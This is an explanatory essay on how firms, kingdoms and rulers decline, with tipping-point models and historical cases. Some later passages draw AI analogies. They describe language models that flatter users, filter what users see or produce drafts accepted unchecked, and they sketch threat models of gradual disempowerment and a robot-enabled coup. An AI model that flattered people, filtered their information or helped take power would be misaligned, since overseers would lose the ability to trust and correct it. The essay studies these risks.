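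We can't be sure when it became too late to save Nokia's phone business. Samsung adopted Android and became the largest smartphone maker by 2012, so an early switch might have worked for Nokia too. But the Taiwanese company HTC made the first Android phone and still lost most of its market within a few years of its 2011 peak. A reasonable guess is that the point of no return came between 2008 and early 2011, when Nokia's sales were still near their peak or rising.

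### Chegg and Stack Overflow

Chegg, an American company, charged students a monthly fee for textbook solutions and answers from human experts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and students could then get many of the same questions answered for free. Chegg's revenue had already stopped growing before the release, and afterward it fell faster every year.

| Year | Revenue ($ millions) | Change from previous year |
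|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 644 | +57% |
| 2021 | 776 | +20% |
| 2022 | 767 | −1% |
| 2023 | 716 | −7% |
| 2024 | 618 | −14% |
| 2025 | About 375 | −39% |

Some of this decline would probably have happened without AI, because closed campuses had brought Chegg extra customers in 2020 and 2021. But by 2025 its revenue was below the $411 million it earned in 2019, before the pandemic. Chegg also blamed Google, which had begun to show AI-written answers above its search results, so fewer students clicked through to Chegg's site.

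Chegg noticed the danger much sooner than Nokia. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the company announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. In May its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was costing it new customers, and the share price fell by almost half in a day. The quick response didn't save the business. Students had little reason to pay for something they could get free elsewhere, so Chegg's original product may have passed the point of no return within months of ChatGPT's release, or even before it. In October 2025 the company announced that it would cut 45% of its staff and concentrate on teaching job skills and languages.

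Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, declined over a longer period. In 2014 its users posted up to about 200,000 new questions a month. That had fallen to a little over 100,000 by the time ChatGPT appeared, and to about 4,000 by December 2025. The company behind the site has lasted better than its community. It sells a private version of its software to businesses and has licensed its archive of answers to AI developers, including OpenAI.

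### From peak to irrelevance

How long each decline took depends on what one measures. If "irrelevance" means falling to about a tenth of the peak, Nokia's smartphone business became irrelevant in five years by market share, but the number of phones it sold was still above that level when Microsoft bought it.

| Measure | Peak | Below half of peak | About a tenth of peak or less |
|---|---|---|---|
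| Nokia's share of smartphone sales | 2007 or earlier | 2011 | 2012 |
| Number of smartphones Nokia sold | 2010 | 2012 | Not before its sale |
| Chegg's revenue | 2021 | 2025 | Not by 2025 |
| New questions on Stack Overflow | 2014 | About 2023 | About 2025 |

These cases are famous because they were fast, so we can't use them to estimate how long a dominant firm usually takes to fall. US Steel also lost nine-tenths of its relative value, but over as much as 83 years. Nokia, Chegg and Stack Overflow each faced a rival product that did the same job better or more cheaply, and their customers could switch within days. Steel buyers could switch too, but only after a rival had built a steelworks.

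Law and ownership also affect how firms end. A court can keep a failing company in business by holding off its creditors, or close it while parts of it still work well. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987, yet Hannah ranks it among the most successful companies on his 1912 list, at five times its original size. Owners can also shorten the final phase of decline by selling a company before it runs out of money, as Nokia's did with the phone business. A declining state has no court above it to hold off its creditors, and its neighbors may prefer to conquer it rather than buy it.

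The people in a failing firm usually have somewhere else to go. Many of Nokia's engineers moved to other companies or founded their own, some with money from Nokia, and its shareholders kept a large business in network equipment. Managers who lose everything they control at work can still vote, own a house and find another job. If people lost control of their economies and governments to AI, they would have no other employer or government to turn to.

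## Why slow weakening can end suddenly: the models

Nokia's smartphone sales kept rising for years while its software fell behind, and then sales collapsed. One explanation for this pattern is a tipping point, a level of pressure beyond which a system's earlier stable state no longer exists. Little seems to change as the pressure rises towards that level, but once the pressure exceeds it, the system can't remain in its earlier state.

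### A tipping point in numbers

Suppose the farms of a kingdom have wealth *x*, on a scale where 100 is the most the land can support. This wealth grows by 0.04*x*(1 − *x*/100) a year, and the crown takes a constant amount *h* to pay its army. The yearly change in wealth is therefore

0.04*x*(1 − *x*/100) − *h*

Farms grow fastest at *x* = 50, by exactly 1 a year. Growth is slower on poor farms, which have little to build on, and on farms near 100, where little good land remains.

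If the crown takes nothing, wealth settles at 100. After a small loss, such as a bad harvest, the farms regain nearly two-thirds of what they lost in 25 years, which we can call the recovery time. If the crown takes 0.96 a year, wealth settles at 60 and the recovery time rises to about 125 years. This also creates a danger line at 40. If wealth falls below 40, it grows by less than the crown takes, so the farms get poorer until nothing is left.

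| Crown's yearly levy (*h*) | Wealth rests at | Danger line | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 years |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 50 years |
| 0.96 | 60 | 40 | 125 years |
| 0.99 | 55 | 45 | 250 years |

When the levy reaches 1, the resting point and the danger line meet at 50. Above 1 there is no resting point, because the farms can never replace what the crown takes. A treasurer who watched only the crown's income would have seen it rise all the way to the tipping point.

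The next table shows how long wealth takes to fall from 50 to zero if the levy then stays at 1.05 or at 1.5.

| Fall in wealth | Years at *h* = 1.05 | Years at *h* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 | 163 | 19 |
| 40 to 30 | 74 | 17 |
| 30 to 20 | 34 | 13 |
| 20 to 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 to 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Whole fall | About 300 | About 68 |

If the army would overthrow any king who lowered the levy, the kingdom passes the point of no return on the day a king raises it above 1. The kingdom then has about 300 years left if he raises it to 1.05, and about 68 if he raises it to 1.5. A kingdom that is declining very slowly may therefore already be past saving.

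Suppose later kings can cut the levy, but only to 0.96. The point of no return then comes later, when wealth drops below 40, which gives them 163 years to act in the slow case and 19 in the fast one. The longer they wait, the bigger the cut they need. Once wealth has fallen to 30, the farms grow by only 0.84 a year, so even a levy of 0.96, once sustainable, would ruin them. Ecologists call this hysteresis. Restoring an ecosystem usually means reducing the pressure well below the level at which it tipped (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*).

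A shock can also ruin the kingdom before the levy reaches 1. At a levy of 0.96, a war that destroys 25 units takes wealth from 60 to 35, below the danger line. The farms then decline for about 150 years until nothing is left, unless the crown lowers the levy. With no levy, the same war would leave wealth at 75 and the farms would recover. The levy has made the kingdom less resilient, and a similar loss of resilience may be why the risk of a state ending rises during its first two centuries.

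The tipping point exists only because the crown takes a fixed amount. If it took a fixed share of the farms' wealth, its demands would shrink as the farms got poorer. Wealth would settle at 50 if the share were 2% a year and at 25 if it were 3%, and would fall smoothly towards zero as the share approached 4%. So whether slow weakening ends suddenly depends partly on whether the pressure eases as the system weakens. The pressure from interest on a debt or from an invading army does not ease in this way.

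### Slow recovery as a warning

Recovery takes longer as the levy approaches 1, which scientists call critical slowing down. Slow recovery might therefore be a sign of a tipping point that can't be seen in the crown's income. Researchers can't directly time an ancient kingdom's recovery from a bad harvest, so they look for two traces that slow recovery leaves in records.

Autocorrelation rises, meaning that each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, because the effects of old shocks linger. Variance also rises, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. If random shocks of the same size hit the kingdom every year, raising the levy from 0 to 0.96 makes the variance of its wealth about five times as large and increases the correlation between measurements taken 25 years apart from about 0.37 to 0.82.

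These signals take a long time to measure. A court would need centuries of good records to tell a recovery time of 50 years from one of 125, and by then the levy might have passed 1.

### Tests on past societies

Farming spread across Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, and in many regions the population grew quickly and then collapsed. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, looked for signs of slow recovery in nine regions. They estimated population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that periods with more dated remains had more people. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven regions. Simulations suggested that dating errors and gaps in the archaeological record were unlikely to explain the pattern.

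But seven out of nine is only a hit rate, which doesn't measure how often the same signals appear where no collapse follows. Some archaeologists also doubt that radiocarbon dates can track population this closely, because separating a real fall from noise generally takes far more dates than researchers have. Downey says in Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* that nobody really knows what caused the collapses.

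Much better records survive from the Pueblo farming societies of the southwestern United States, because tree rings in their building timber can show the exact year a tree was felled. Before their work on aging states, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted how many of these dates fell in each year, in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Building boomed and then collapsed five times between about 500 and 1300 CE. Most of the collapses coincided with changes in pottery, architecture and where people lived.

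The researchers removed the long-term trend from each boom and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both measures rose before four of the five collapses. To test whether the rises could be due to chance, they compared each series with 1,000 randomized versions. Taken together, rises in autocorrelation this strong would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Drought alone doesn't explain the collapses, since conditions for growing maize were sometimes worse in the middle of a boom than at its end.

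The researchers use tree-cutting as an indirect measure of people's support for the existing way of life. They illustrate how that support could give way with a model in which each person is either content or wants change. The average attitude *A* runs from −1, if everyone is content, to +1, if everyone wants change. Without random shocks, next year's average attitude is tanh(*P* + *cA*), where *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is the pressure to agree with others, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

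With strong pressure to conform, say *c* = 2, about 2% of people want change when *P* is zero, and still only 10% do when *P* is 0.5. The tipping point comes when *P* is about 0.53. Just above it, discontent spreads until about 99% want change. An official who surveyed people shortly before the tipping point would have found a large and fairly stable majority against change.

Only the last and most dramatic collapse, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s, came without a clear warning. Scheffer and colleagues attribute it to outside pressures, including a severe drought. But the final boom was short, so noise in the data might have hidden a real signal. The researchers also chose the date of each collapse by eye, though their results for autocorrelation held up when they varied other choices, such as the length of the window.

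*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) used different evidence and did find a warning before the same departure. It compared Mesa Verde, in the Four Corners region, with the Zuni area farther south, using surveys of more than 1,000 dwellings in each area to measure how much settlement size varied in each 50-year period. The variation increased sharply in both places before the late 1200s. Perhaps 20,000 people or more then left Mesa Verde for good. The people of Zuni stayed, but within a generation they moved from scattered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, with no direct evidence of violence.

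The signal therefore appeared before both an abandonment and a peaceful reorganization. Variation in the size of public plazas rose only before the abandonment, at Mesa Verde, but a difference between two cases could easily be chance. At Zuni, variation in settlement size rose because a few large villages had already appeared among many small ones, so the rise seems to have been more the start of the reorganization than a warning of it.

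### False alarms

Researchers chose these societies because they were known to have collapsed or changed, and choosing cases this way can produce false warning signals. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and found that common warning signals gave more false positives than usual in these cases. Suppose the levy in the model kingdom stays at 0.96 while harvests vary. Wealth usually stays near 60, but a long run of bad years may eventually push it below 40. A historian who studied only the kingdoms where this happened would often see wider swings and slower recoveries before the collapse, even though the resting point and the danger line had never moved.

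To measure false alarms, researchers need cases in which no tipping point occurred. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on long plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that led up to an apparent tipping point and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. In monthly data, one machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching tipping points but also raised an alarm for 80% of the other series. At those rates, 44 series of the first kind and 242 of the second would produce about 40 correct alarms and more than 190 false ones.

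Many sudden changes in the lakes did not look like tipping points. The researchers examined plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of the 18 groups met their criteria for a tipping point. In some of the others, plankton numbers changed abruptly, but the lake's temperature and nutrients did not show the pattern that a tipping point should leave.

A system can also tip without slowing down first. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews systems that changed abruptly without slowing down and others that slowed down but did not change abruptly. A king who raised the levy from 0.5 to 1.5 in a single year would give no statistical warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that some systems recover faster as they approach a tipping point, and that even a genuine signal doesn't show when the change will come. *Critical slowing down in hive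 temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) finds no usable warning of colony collapse in beehives.

### Three accounts of decline

The levy in the model kingdom stands for whatever is wearing a society down, but the model doesn't explain why that pressure should rise. Joseph Tainter attributes the rise to diminishing returns to complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, rules and specialists, and each addition eventually achieves less than the one before. *Theories and Models* gives the modern example of the United States, which needed twice as many scientists and engineers and three times the investment to produce as many patent applications in 1958 as in 1946. Rome's early conquests were so profitable that its citizens stopped paying taxes, but later wars cost more than they brought in, and the state debased its coins to cover the difference.

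Suppose a state with *c* units of complexity gains 20√*c* in resources a year from them and uses *c* to maintain them. Its surplus peaks at 100 a year when it has 100 units, then falls to 75 at 225 units, 36 at 324 and zero at 400. The surplus can cover a drought loss of 50 at 225 units but not at 324. If the state keeps adding complexity, it weakens gradually for generations, and then a drought like those it has often survived brings it down.

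Tainter's account therefore predicts a long weakening, with the date of the end depending on the next large shock. It is less clear about how fast the fall is. Tainter defines collapse as rapid, yet *Theories and Models* describes Rome's negative returns as lasting 400 years. Evidence against the account would be that states often collapsed while their returns were still rising, or that states with falling returns survived shocks as well as others did. But nobody has a reliable way to measure what an ancient bureaucracy achieved for its cost. A state may also escape collapse by simplifying. Tainter has pointed to the Byzantine Empire, which lost many of its richest provinces in the 7th century and survived with a cheaper army and administration.

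The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi addresses speed more directly in *The Seneca Effect* (2017). The name comes from the Roman philosopher's remark that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid." In the simplest version of Bardi's model, people turn a limited resource into capital, such as fishing boats, which they use to extract more of the resource. Capital then rises and falls at about the same speed. Bardi adds a third quantity that he calls pollution, though it could also stand for bureaucracy. Pollution accumulates as capital grows, and it wears capital away. Because most of it accumulates late, it barely slows growth but makes the decline much steeper.

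The Seneca effect is easier to test, since anyone can compare how long something took to grow with how long it took to fall. There are clear exceptions, such as US Steel, which was a giant from its foundation in 1901 and then lost ground for most of a century. The fossil evidence on marine genera is mixed. If the effect is only a tendency, refuting it would require a representative sample in which declines usually took as long as rises, not just a few exceptions.

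In the third account, disempowerment spirals, a threat weakens its target's ability to respond. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* gives the example of organized crime taking over a city. The gang intimidates witnesses, bribes the police and gets a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, so each success makes the next one easier. A threat can damage the ability to reason (to notice the problem and work out what to do), as when Nokia's middle managers were afraid to report bad news. It can damage the ability to act, as when the western Roman court lost the African taxes that might have paid for an army to retake Africa. It can also damage the ability to coordinate, as when distrust stops people who all see the danger from working together. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes similar feedback between economic, cultural and political losses of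 influence to AI.

A spiral should speed up as it goes, but how long it takes depends on the threat. HIV takes years to destroy an immune system, while a bank run can take days. *Disempowerment spirals* places the point of no return well before the end, when the victim still has considerable power but no longer enough to contain the threat.

This account would be less plausible if the ability to respond usually stayed intact until a single blow destroyed it, or if it usually grew with the threat. It often does grow with the threat. For example, the United States spent far more on security after the attacks of September 2001 than before. The essay suggests that most risks to humanity's survival involve a spiral of some kind, but concedes that it has no tight argument for this.

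### Fitting a model after the event

Someone who knows how a history ended can usually find a version of these models that fits it. In the model kingdom, a fall from 50 to zero implies a levy of about 2.4 if it takes 30 years, 1.29 if it takes 100, and 1.0056 if it takes 1,000. No chronicle records the growth rate or the danger line of a real kingdom, so a historian could choose whichever values gave the right date. The historian could also cite a drought if the kingdom fell while the levy was still below 1, or new land if it survived with the levy above 1.

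Adding detail to a model can make this worse. *Theories and Models* warns that simulations of past societies often have many adjustable parameters and risk becoming "a very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise". Disempowerment spirals can be fitted to history without any parameters, because a historian can find damage to all three abilities in almost any failing government.

In a fairer test, researchers would fix the model before looking at the outcomes. They could take 100 states in their 150th year, including some that lasted for centuries more, and calculate the warning signals using only earlier records. They could then check whether the states with the strongest signals were more likely to fall in the next 50 years. Finding 100 states with good enough records would be difficult. The Pueblo study needed a count for every year, and for most ancient states we don't have even one reliable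 figure per decade.

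## Rulers who lost control to their own servants

A ruler can lose control of a state while it stays rich and well defended. Egypt had just won a war when the sultan's own soldiers killed him in 1250, and British kings became figureheads while their country was building a vast empire. In this respect, these cases resemble what many people fear from AI more closely than the fall of Rome does.

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a king, relies on an agent, such as a governor, to act for him. The agent has aims of his own and knows more about the work than the principal. If a distant province sends less tax than usual, the king can't easily tell whether the harvest failed or the governor kept the money. He can send inspectors, but then he has to trust them. If he pays the governor by results, the governor will focus on whatever the king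 measures. Checking is expensive, so most principals put up with some laziness and theft, but much more rarely, the agent ends up with the principal's power.

### Egypt's slave soldiers

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking essay by Reed and Humzah Khan, tells the story of Egypt's slave soldiers as a failure of alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended. From the 9th century, the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad bought boys from outside the Islamic world, preferably Turks, and trained them as soldiers for ten to fifteen years, hoping they would be more dependable than tribal allies. By the end of their training the boys had become Muslims, and their master freed them and gave them income from land. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". Two rules limited how much power mamluks could build up over generations. Their sons were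 freeborn Muslims and so couldn't become mamluks, and their land went back to the state when they died.

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the Ayyubid sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives and built up a regiment of mamluks, or slave soldiers, called the Bahriyya. Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih died that November, during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, had once been a slave herself. According to *Shajar al-Durr*, a study of her reign, she was already running the kingdom during his last illness. She hid his death until the army and the senior officials had agreed to accept his son Turanshah, who was governing a province in what is now southeastern Turkey.

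Turanshah arrived in February 1250, and in April his father's army destroyed the crusaders and captured Louis. The new sultan then gave the best posts to companions he had brought with him, dismissed his father's commanders and broke a promise to grant Alexandria to the leader of the Bahriyya regiment. People said that when he was drunk he cut the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. On May 2, after a banquet, a member of the regiment attacked him but wounded him only slightly. Turanshah publicly blamed the Bahriyya, who then had little to lose by killing him. They trapped him in a wooden tower, got him to come down and killed him beside the Nile.

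The new rulers at first kept up the appearance of Ayyubid rule. They made Shajar al-Durr sultan and put Aybak, a former mamluk, in command of the army. Aybak married her that summer and took the throne. For a time a six-year-old Ayyubid boy was the nominal ruler, until the regime imprisoned him. Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years. They also took control of recruitment, so that only mamluks could buy and train new ones.

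El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, argues that the slave soldiers probably had help. One chronicle mentions 23 conspirators, including influential people from the old sultan's circle. While the Bahriyya surrounded the tower, ordinary soldiers began to arm themselves, but their sergeants calmed them and said the attack was for the best. Husam al-Din, a freeborn commander whom Turanshah had recently dismissed, had a large cavalry force nearby and did nothing. In a better-known chronicle, he sets out to help and learns on the way that the sultan is already dead, but the chronicle's author was his close friend. The conspirators then offered the top posts to al-Salih's old associates, including Husam al-Din, and to none of the Bahriyya. On this evidence, the coup looks less like a slave revolt than an effort by a dead ruler's staff, both slave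 and free, to remove an heir who meant to replace them.

Reed and Khan are also wrong to describe the mamluks as perfectly obedient at first. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) recounts that most of al-Salih's own mamluks deserted him before he came to power in Egypt. He owed his throne partly to a conspiracy in 1240, in which another prince's mamluks helped depose his brother. Al-Salih distrusted these conspirators enough to arrest several, yet by 1241 most of his commanders were his own former mamluks. Lev describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion and later dispersed. He also doubts that it saved Egypt at the battle of Mansura, because the claim comes from a chronicler who wanted to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs.

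The Ayyubids' dependence on their mamluks therefore grew for at least nine years, but they lost control of Egypt very quickly. El-Merheb thinks Turanshah was briefly close to securing his rule after the victory in April. If so, the loss became irreversible at most a few weeks before his death. Holt notes that the family also lost Syria within little over a decade. Turanshah had seen the danger, and his preparations against it set off the coup. He might have survived if he had kept his father's free commanders on his side until he had dealt with the Bahriyya.

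The mamluks then had the same problem with their own subordinates. Their sultans reigned for 5.7 years on average, and rival commanders killed most of them, according to a historian quoted in Beaumont (2004).

### Control of speech, papers and drafts

A ruler can also lose control while still making every decision, if someone else controls what he knows. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes three ways servants of Chinese emperors gained effective control while the emperors kept formal control.

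Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, gained control over his emperor by making officials afraid to tell the truth. In 207 BCE he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some said it was a horse, some said it was a deer, and others kept quiet. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. He now knew which officials would lie for him, and the rest knew they could be punished for contradicting him. The emperor could no longer rely on what they told him, even as rebellions spread across his empire. Within weeks Zhao forced him to kill himself. The story comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and he or his sources may have embellished it.

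Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs gained power by deciding which papers reached the emperor. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, emperors used eunuchs to carry orders to their generals because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. The eunuchs gradually began to choose which reports the emperor saw first and which could wait. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back a report of famine until he had approved a military campaign.

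The Tang eunuchs controlled soldiers as well as paperwork. From the 780s they commanded the main palace army, and from the 820s they chose most of the emperors. In 835 one emperor backed a plot to kill the leading eunuchs, but it failed, and they killed more than a thousand people in revenge. By then they clearly held effective control, but the dynasty continued in name until a general ended it in 907.

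Ming emperors let officials draft their replies to reports. The founder of the dynasty abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone, but there were far more reports than one man could handle. Officials called grand secretaries began attaching a slip to each report with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own answer. Approving a draft was much quicker than working through the whole case from the beginning, so emperors usually approved it.

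But Ming emperors could take control back. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the grand secretaries, ran the government for ten years while the Wanli emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor purged his allies and seized his family's property. Later in his reign, Wanli left many senior posts empty for years, and the secretaries couldn't fill them without him. The most likely reason the Ming differed from the Tang is that the grand secretaries had no army.

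Niu compares each method with a feature of current AI systems. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, so the models can learn to tell users what they want to hear, like the officials who called a deer a horse. Many systems search a large collection of documents and pass on only those they rank highest, so the user never sees the rest. Language models also write fluent drafts that are much easier to accept than to check. In 2023 a lawyer in New York filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. The court penalized him because he was formally responsible for the brief, though he had neither written nor checked it.

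### A test on ten countries

If a government's digital systems absorb failures quietly, the public should hear about fewer of them. Niu tested this on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, checking whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based on media reports and similar sources, listed any AI failure for each country in each year. Niu compared this with the United Nations' score for the country's online public services in the previous year, which runs from 0 to 1. When a country's score rose by 0.1, its chance of having a listed incident fell by about ten percentage points. The score made no clear difference to the number of incidents per head.

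This is weak evidence, partly because the sample is only 80 observations from ten countries. The main result falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second method barely passes it, but could use only six of the countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. With so few countries, one or two outliers could produce the whole pattern. The UN also publishes its scores only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than they seem to.

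Even a much larger sample wouldn't show that failures were being hidden. Countries with better online services may have fewer failures, and Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a government has fewer failures or discloses fewer. The test is also a poor match for the argument it is meant to support, because many incidents in the database involve companies' products, such as chatbots and self-driving cars, and have nothing to do with who briefs a minister or drafts a decision.

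The scandals over Australia's Robodebt scheme and Dutch childcare benefits are more relevant. In both, governments that relied on automated systems wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people, and the scale of the harm took years to become clear. Both countries had excellent digital services. But we know about these cases because they came out, so we can't infer from them how often such failures stay hidden.

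### The British crown

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used the English monarchy as a precedent in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He asked how kings who owned everything and had absolute power could end up as figureheads who could do very little. His co-author Jan Kulveit gives the example of the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from customs offices that began around the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The tax office still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides anything about it.

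A critic replied online to an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I and James II both defied Parliament, and Charles was executed in 1649 and James deposed in 1688. The American colonies then rebelled against George III, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, according to the critic, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked, because they could see that they might otherwise be overthrown. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in a few countries, followed by bloodless surrenders elsewhere.

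The dates support each side for part of the story.

| Date | What the monarch lost | Violence or threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1649 | Charles I's life, and the monarchy until 1660 | Civil war |
| 1689 | The power to raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament | Invasion, and the flight of James II |
| After 1708 | The veto over new laws, which no monarch has used since | None directly |
| 1760 | The income from crown lands, in exchange for a fixed allowance | None |
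| 1832 | The power to stop electoral reform | Riots and fear of revolution |
| 1835 | The power to keep a government that the House of Commons opposed | None directly |

The critic is right about the 17th century. Charles I had ruled without Parliament for eleven years before he ran out of money, and it took a war to defeat him. His execution didn't settle the matter, because his son regained most of the crown's powers in 1660. The settlement of 1689 lasted, largely because the king then had to ask Parliament regularly for money.

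William III, who took the throne in 1689, chose his own ministers, directed foreign policy and led his army in person. His successors lost these powers over the next century and a half, though nobody overthrew any of them. Ministers needed a majority in the House of Commons to raise money, so kings gradually found that ministers without one were no use to them. George III could still bring down a government in 1783. In 1801 he blocked a plan to let Catholics sit in Parliament, so the execution of Louis XVI eight years earlier hadn't frightened him into giving way. William IV was the last monarch to try replacing a government, in 1834, but his new prime minister, Robert Peel, couldn't win a majority and resigned the following April.

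The crown's growing need for Parliament's money explains fairly well why it lost its powers in this order and why the process took so long. Fear of another 1688 may have motivated every concession, but it doesn't explain the order or the slow pace. Its influence is also hard to test, because an unspoken threat could explain almost anything a king gave up.

Duvenaud's starting point is also exaggerated. English kings were never truly absolute, since they had long needed the cooperation of nobles and, for most taxes, the consent of Parliament. And the ministers who stopped obeying the king had to answer to Parliament instead, and later to a growing number of voters.

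The British crown therefore suffered a violent break first and a long, mostly peaceful loss of power afterward. Duvenaud expects the reverse order with AI. In the interview, he says the most likely course is a gradual weakening, as armies automate and people lose their connections to the state, followed by something fast, such as a coup. Coups are difficult today because their leaders must persuade many soldiers to go along. With an army of robots, a few people with the right computer access might be enough. The Egyptian coup fits his order better than the British case does. It also shows why soldiers matter, since it succeeded partly because the sergeants and free commanders chose not to intervene.

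### The English aristocracy

Duvenaud thinks the English aristocracy may be a better example than the crown. Before the Industrial Revolution, the great families owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the wealth that industry created went to other people. As far as he understands, the families ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

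That last point is probably wrong for the first century of industrialization. Many landowners made fortunes from the coal under their estates, from canals and railways that crossed them, and from rents in growing cities. They also controlled Parliament for much of that time and used it to protect themselves. From 1815 to 1846, the Corn Laws supported the value of farmland by keeping out cheap foreign grain.

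The claim is more plausible for the period after about 1880. Steamships and railways brought in American wheat, and the price of wheat in Britain more than halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Rents fell, the government began to tax large inheritances more heavily in 1894, and many families sold land. Landowners kept their political power a little longer. Lord Salisbury led the government from the House of Lords until 1902, and the Lords could veto legislation until 1911.

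The aristocracy began to lose its position roughly a hundred years after the first cotton mills opened. The loss was gradual, and the landowners had plenty of time to respond. Some invested successfully in the new economy, which is one reason a few of the old families are still very rich. But the industrialists had never been the landowners' servants, so the aristocracy's decline looks more like that of a dominant firm whose rivals found a better source of income than that of a ruler whose own staff took over.

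### How long the title outlasts the power

In the cases where servants did take over, formal control ended anywhere from weeks after effective control to not at all.

| Who lost control | To whom | Effective control ended | Formal control ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second Qin emperor | His chancellor | By 207 BCE | Within weeks |
| Tang emperors | Palace eunuchs | Between the 760s and 835 | 907 |
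| Ming emperors | Grand secretaries | Only for certain periods | 1644, to rebels |
| Ayyubid sultans of Egypt | Slave soldiers and their allies | May 1250 | Within a few years |
| British monarchs | Ministers backed by Parliament | By 1835 | Has not ended |

A ruler's title can survive because it is useful to the people who hold power. The mamluks displayed an Ayyubid child because many of their subjects still expected an Ayyubid to rule. The Tang eunuchs could never have become emperors, so they needed an emperor in order to give orders in his name.

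### Servants who never took over

All these cases are on the list because a ruler lost control. Almost every ruler in history has relied on soldiers and officials, and people rarely write about the ones who stayed loyal. To learn how often takeovers happen, we would need to count them as well.

The Ayyubids provide some of the missing cases. Lev mentions mamluk regiments that belonged to al-Salih's grandfather, father and uncles. Some of their members conspired or changed sides, and one regiment helped replace a sultan with his brother, but none of the regiments took the throne. Each had rivals, including Kurdish commanders and the mamluks of other princes. Al-Salih had imprisoned or dismissed many of the commanders who might have counterbalanced his mamluks, which may be why his regiment could take the throne when earlier ones had not.

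The Ottoman sultans, who conquered mamluk Egypt in 1517, had a slave infantry of their own called the Janissaries. The corps dated from the 14th century but didn't kill a sultan until 1622, when Osman II was apparently planning to replace it. Janissaries deposed several later sultans but always replaced them with another member of the dynasty. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, after spending years building up loyal artillery and winning over religious leaders and some Janissary officers. Unlike Osman and Turanshah, he didn't threaten his soldiers until he had others to protect him. His dynasty lasted almost another century.

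The British army has shown restraint for even longer, with no overthrow of its own government since 1689, though an English army had taken power earlier. Parliament created the New Model Army in 1645 to fight Charles I. In December 1648 its soldiers shut out the members of Parliament who wanted a settlement with the king, which cleared the way for his execution. In 1653 their general, Oliver Cromwell, closed what was left of Parliament.

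Parliament kept the later army in check mainly through law and money. It voted the army's pay for only a year at a time. The law that let officers punish mutiny and desertion also expired unless Parliament renewed it, usually every year. An army that turned on Parliament would soon have had no legal pay and no legal way to enforce discipline. Most officers also came from the same landowning families as the members of Parliament, so they had little to gain from a coup. Even so, the army sometimes limited what a government could do. In 1914 dozens of officers stationed in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than act against Protestants in Ulster who opposed Irish self-government, and the government gave way.

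Because all these checks operated together, British history can't show which mattered most. India and Pakistan allow a better comparison, since they divided the same colonial army in 1947. Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, and India's never have. India's government abolished the post of commander-in-chief over all its forces and gave the army, navy and air force separate heads. It also had a strong ruling party and held regular elections. Pakistan lost its two most important civilian leaders within about four years of independence and held no direct national election until 1970. The comparison is imperfect, because Pakistan's army also began with a much larger role relative to the rest of the state.

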